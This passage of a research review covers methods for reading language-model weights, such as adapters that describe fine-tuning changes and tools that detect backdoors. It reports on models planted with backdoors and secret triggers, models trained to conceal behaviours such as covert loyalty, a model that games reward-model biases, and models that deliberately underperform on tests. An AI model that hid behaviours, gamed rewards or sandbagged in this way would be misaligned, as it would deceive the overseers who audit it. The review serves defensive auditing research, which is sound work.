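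The model could still find a fact in a text and reason about it, but it was worse at supplying one from memory. It mostly retained common facts. Accuracy changed by a few points at most for relations such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 per cent for the chief executives of companies. The researchers ranked the relations by an indirect measure of how common they are, taken from a related model, so the pattern is approximate.

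The edit also made the model worse at arithmetic, so the flat directions hold more than facts. In one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning exactly until the final sum, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It was also somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Most factual answers survived the edit, and the experiment covered only three layers, so it doesn't show that all facts are in flat directions.

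The result supports part of Bushnaq's suggestion that researchers could separate stored data from the rest of a network, like the contents of a hard disk. Merullo and colleagues, who include Bushnaq, removed most recitation of memorised texts. They didn't need to label those texts to split up the weights, although they did use such labels to choose the layers. But the method separates memorised material in bulk and doesn't show which direction holds which fact.

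It also suggests a risk for any coarse-graining designed to preserve average behaviour. Suppose a model has to name a particular company's chief executive once in a million tokens, and forgetting the name raises the loss on that token by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.00001. A coarse-grained description allowed to raise the average loss by 0.01 could lose 1,000 such facts, and if it drops the flattest directions first, rare facts may be among the first it loses. An auditor could protect a fact by adding the model's answer about it to the observables, but only if they already know which fact to ask about.

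## Can a trained model say in words what a change of weights did?

All the methods so far require someone to work out what the weights, or parts of them, mean. Another approach trains a language model to describe weights in sentences. It learns from weight differences, which are the changes that further training (fine-tuning) makes to a model's weights. Researchers can produce thousands of these and choose beforehand what each round of fine-tuning should teach, so they know roughly how to describe each difference without a theory of what makes weights encode a proposition.

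### Training on changes with known descriptions

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced this method as Diff Interpretation Tuning. It has five steps:

1. Choose a question, such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and an answer, such as "Harry Potter".
2. Have a language model write conversations in the style of a Harry Potter fan.
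3. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on these conversations, and repeat with thousands of other topics. Each copy now differs from the base model by a change with a known description.
4. Train one further small addition to the weights, the adapter. Add it to each fine-tuned model in turn, ask the question, and adjust only the adapter so that the right answer becomes more probable.
5. Add the finished adapter to a model fine-tuned on a new topic, and ask the question.

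If W is the base model's weights, Δi the change in model i, A the adapter, q the question and yi the right answer, the training minimises the average over all the models of

−ln P(yi | q, W + Δi + A)

A right answer with probability 0.05 contributes 3.0 to this average, and one with probability 0.9 contributes 0.1. W, A and q are the same for every model, so the adapter can do well only if its effect depends on Δi.

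### Hidden topics and news headlines

In the first experiment, each fine-tuned model had a favourite topic that it brought up only after a secret trigger, a code with a particular three-digit prefix. One model brought up basketball when the code began with 432 and otherwise answered normally. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 such weight differences, trained the adapter on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100, without including the trigger in the question.

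The second experiment used 8,860 weight differences, again with 100 held out. For each, a language model wrote a headline (for example, about a dragon boat race in Vancouver) and then 100 news stories that spread the headline's content over several paragraphs. Fine-tuning used only the stories, and the adapter had to produce the headline.

Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages for two models with 4 billion weights each.

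| Method | Topics, Qwen3-4B | Topics, Gemma3-4B | Headlines, Qwen3-4B | Headlines, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 4.82 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 1.16 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Same question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Goel and colleagues also tried guessing the topic from a model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. This scored only 1.38 on Qwen3-4B, but when each question included the trigger, it did about as well as the adapter did without the trigger. On headlines, the adapter beat the simpler method of asking the model for a news story and summarising it.

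The topic adapter also worked on some kinds of changes that were not in its training data. It scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the question. It was trained only on rank-one changes, but it worked on changes of higher rank and, less reliably, on models whose weights had all changed.

However, it did not transfer to a different kind of content. As the table shows, each adapter was almost useless on the other task. A version trained to name the trigger instead of the topic failed on all 100 test cases in each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that this task may be inherently harder, just as finding the password that makes a program print "yes" is harder than seeing that the program can print it. An auditor might therefore learn that a model inserts security flaws but not that it does so when the year appears to be 2024.

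The headlines are full propositions, but the experiment doesn't show that the models believed them. Fine-tuning taught each model to write certain stories when asked for news, and the adapter's answer summarises those stories. A model that treated the stories as fiction might give the same answer.

### Single facts are harder

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) tested something closer to a proposition such as "Paris is the capital of France". They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on questions and answers that taught either one fact or one behaviour, and trained a second copy of the model, the Reader, to describe the resulting weight changes. They kept only facts that the model couldn't supply before fine-tuning but could supply afterwards, so a failure meant that the Reader had missed something the model had learned.

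In 100 attempts at each new change, the Reader was right at least once for 2 per cent of the facts and 16 per cent of the behaviours. With the correct change in place, each token of the right description was on average about 13 per cent more probable than with another change of the same type. That makes a ten-token description about 3.5 times as likely, so the Reader extracts some information, but rarely enough to state the fact.

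These results are much worse than those for headlines. Several differences between the tasks could explain this. In Goel and colleagues' headline experiment, every answer was a headline, and each weight difference came from 100 stories about one event. Chen and colleagues' Reader had to handle both facts and behaviours, and its prompts did not indicate the subject at all.

### Larger models and hidden behaviours

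The most direct successor is *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They used Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, and hundreds of fine-tuned versions with more varied behaviours, including backdoors and harmful role-play. They also added a second training stage that teaches the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.

Their main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviours, such as covert loyalty to a country. A team including some of the same researchers had given the models these behaviours and then trained them not to admit them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right 59 per cent of the time when the agent could use the adapter, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. This is a modest advantage, and an auditor would still have to work out which of the ten guesses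 to believe.

The adapter was better at naming behaviours than at finding the reason for them. One model, which had learned to exploit biases in a reward model (a program that scores answers during training), described 16 of its 52 implanted behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. It never mentioned their shared aim of getting high scores.

Two papers have since examined how well the method works on unfamiliar models. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an adapter for Qwen3-14B quickly memorised its 520 training models and then stopped improving on AuditBench. They created extra examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and combining their descriptions. This raised the share of correct answers by 4.7 percentage points, to roughly 20 per cent, but the gain was only 0.36 points on AuditBench's hardest group of models.

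Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied the side effects of fine-tuning rather than implanted behaviours. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and measured whether each had become more or less willing than its base model to comply with harmful requests. They then tested whether their adapter could report the direction of the change. For new models and new kinds of request, it was right 56 per cent of the time on Qwen3-14B and 52 per cent on Gemma3-12B, compared with 48 and 51 per cent for always giving the most common answer. In some of the other tests, simple classifiers trained on the models' activations did about as well as the adapter.

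### Does the adapter read the weights?

It is not clear that these adapters translate weights at all. When a layer receives activations x, it computes

(W + Δ + A)x = Wx + Δx + Ax

The adapter's term, Ax, depends on the activations, so Δ can affect it only by changing activations from earlier layers. Goel and colleagues ask whether their method mainly interprets weights or activations.

Shenoy and colleagues think their adapter brings out something the model can already represent. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-one adapter in a single layer achieved 69 per cent of the full adapter's performance. Adding one fixed vector to the activations at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Additions this small could hardly contain a general mapping from weights to English, but they could put the model into a state in which it describes its own behaviour.

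Other researchers give the numbers that represent a weight change to a separate model, without running the fine-tuned one. Different numbers can represent the same change, as with rescaled ReLU units, so *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) first converts every change to a standard form. Its method predicts properties such as the fine-tuned model's performance, but it doesn't write sentences.

*LoRAcles* trains language models to take a weight difference as input and answer questions about it. They learn from up to 100,000 weight differences, each produced by fine-tuning on a small set of ordinary documents and paired with questions about those documents, so nobody has to invent a behaviour for each example. The paper reports the best results so far on AuditBench and the first real success at describing triggers, at least those defined by meaning. But the models often make things up, and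 they describe only the most prominent changes.

By contrast, in *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover instruction documents that had been converted into weight differences, and had little success using the numbers alone. A classifier could use them to pick the right document out of 237 candidates every time, but a model trained to write the document extracted only about one bit of information about a 1,000-token text. When they instead ran the changed model with a small writing adapter, it recovered 39 to 44 per cent of the key instructions.

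Even that success depended on how the weight difference had been made. When the original training taught the model to follow the document's instructions without making it produce the text, the writing adapter recovered only 1 to 2 per cent of the instructions. The changed models did follow many of the instructions, so the weights held the information in a form that affected behaviour but that the adapter couldn't turn into text.

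### What the labels teach

Training on labelled examples also teaches a model what kind of answer to give. An adapter trained only on answers that name a topic will name a topic, even if the weight change also made the model dangerous. Shenoy and colleagues found that when a model has none of the behaviours in the training examples, their adapter still tends to describe one of those behaviours.

The choice of training examples can also suppress correct descriptions. When Shenoy and colleagues included models with harmless roles, such as a safety-conscious medical expert, among the training examples, the share of correct descriptions on AuditBench fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. They suspect that these examples taught the adapter to expect harmless answers.

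The labels themselves may be wrong, because in most of this work they describe what the researchers meant to teach, which may differ from what the model learned. For instance, Goel and colleagues' models didn't always bring up their topic when the trigger was present. Yoshida and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each model's behaviour, but their labels can cover only what they measured.

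Many of the answers are in the first person, such as "I add errors when someone asks me to fix spelling". This phrasing is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the training labels were also written in the first person. The answers resemble entries in Chalmers's proposed log of a system's attitudes, but the model isn't trained to distinguish a belief from a goal or a habit unless the labels make that distinction.

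### Checking a translation

A sentence about behaviour can be true or false, and an auditor can test it on new prompts. If the adapter's answer is that the model adds errors when it corrects spelling, the auditor can give the model misspelled texts to correct. This check works even if nobody knows how the adapter produced its answer. It is harder when the behaviour has an unknown trigger, because a failed test might only mean that the prompt lacked the trigger.

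The answer doesn't show which weights support it. Parameter decomposition of the weight difference might identify them, but a description can also be correct without coming from the weights. In Swadha and colleagues' tests, the writing model that read only the numbers recovered 22.7 per cent of the key instructions. It still recovered 22.5 per cent when given the weights for a different document, so it was mostly writing plausible instructions that would suit many documents. The same swap reduced recovery to below 2 per cent for the method that ran the changed model.

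The developer ceselder, in *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, used a similar comparison to find out why an early weight-reading model scored zero on AuditBench. Matching and mismatched weights gave the same results, which meant the model had never learned to use its input. A later version with consistently scaled weights did learn. At least one of its six answers was right for 48 per cent of the models tested, though only 13 per cent of individual answers were right. Replacing the official reference description with a loose paraphrase multiplied scores by 1.3 to 2.5.

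A second check is to supply a weight change that contains nothing to describe. Chen and colleagues included empty and random changes in training, paired with answers stating that the model had learned nothing new. Counting false statements also matters, because a long answer can include the truth by luck. In the more successful of Swadha and colleagues' methods, 39 per cent of the statements had no support in the original document.

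Swadha and colleagues also compared their results with what someone could write without the weights. In one experiment, an AI agent ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side and wrote instructions based on the differences. When the fine-tuned model had learned an arbitrary habit, such as checking its inventory just before the winning move in a text game, the agent stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions. But for ordinary skill at the game, an agent that never saw the fine-tuned model wrote instructions that were just as useful by trial and error.

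False alarms become a serious problem when the behaviour is rare. Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on two models that deliberately did badly on tests. It described something like this behaviour in 33.0 per cent of its answers about those models and in 15.8 per cent of its answers about comparable models without the behaviour. If 1 model in 100 has the behaviour, one such answer raises the probability that a given model has it from 1 per cent to only about 2 per cent.

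### From a small change to a whole model

A weight difference is much easier to describe than a whole model. A rank-one change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes 8,192 numbers to specify, while the full matrix has nearly 17 million. The change also usually has one main effect, and the base model serves as a comparison.

Goel and colleagues ask whether a larger version of their adapter could describe the base model itself. Shenoy and colleagues tested a limited version of this idea by training an adapter on top of a model that already had a hidden behaviour, which none of the labels mentioned. The adapter described the behaviour in 8 to 10 per cent of its answers, compared with 22 to 26 per cent when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. Even the lower rate was an improvement, because the model never described the behaviour without an adapter. But when they applied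 an adapter to an ordinary base model, many of the behaviours it described came from its training examples.

In principle, a whole model is also a weight difference, the change from its random starting weights. But the adapter method needs a base model that can already answer questions in English, which a random network can't do. A separate reader would avoid that problem, but it would need thousands of large models with known descriptions. Fine-tuning makes labelled changes easy to produce because researchers decide what to add, but nobody has a complete description of even one large language model to use as a label.

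In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read entire networks of only about 2,000 weights, without a base model for comparison. It answered fixed questions, such as whether a network had dead neurons. Although its training included no backdoors, its answers ranked a network with a standard backdoor above a clean one 93 per cent of the time, and 81 per cent across a wider range of attacks. At a setting that caught 94 per cent of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20 per cent of clean networks. The researchers conclude that it detects statistical signs of a backdoor, not the mechanism.

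They had also tried to make the language model calculate a single network layer's output from that layer's weights. Its accuracy plateaued at 45 per cent, the same as a classifier that ignored the weights. The model reached 99 per cent on whole networks only when ordinary code performed the steps between the matrix multiplications.
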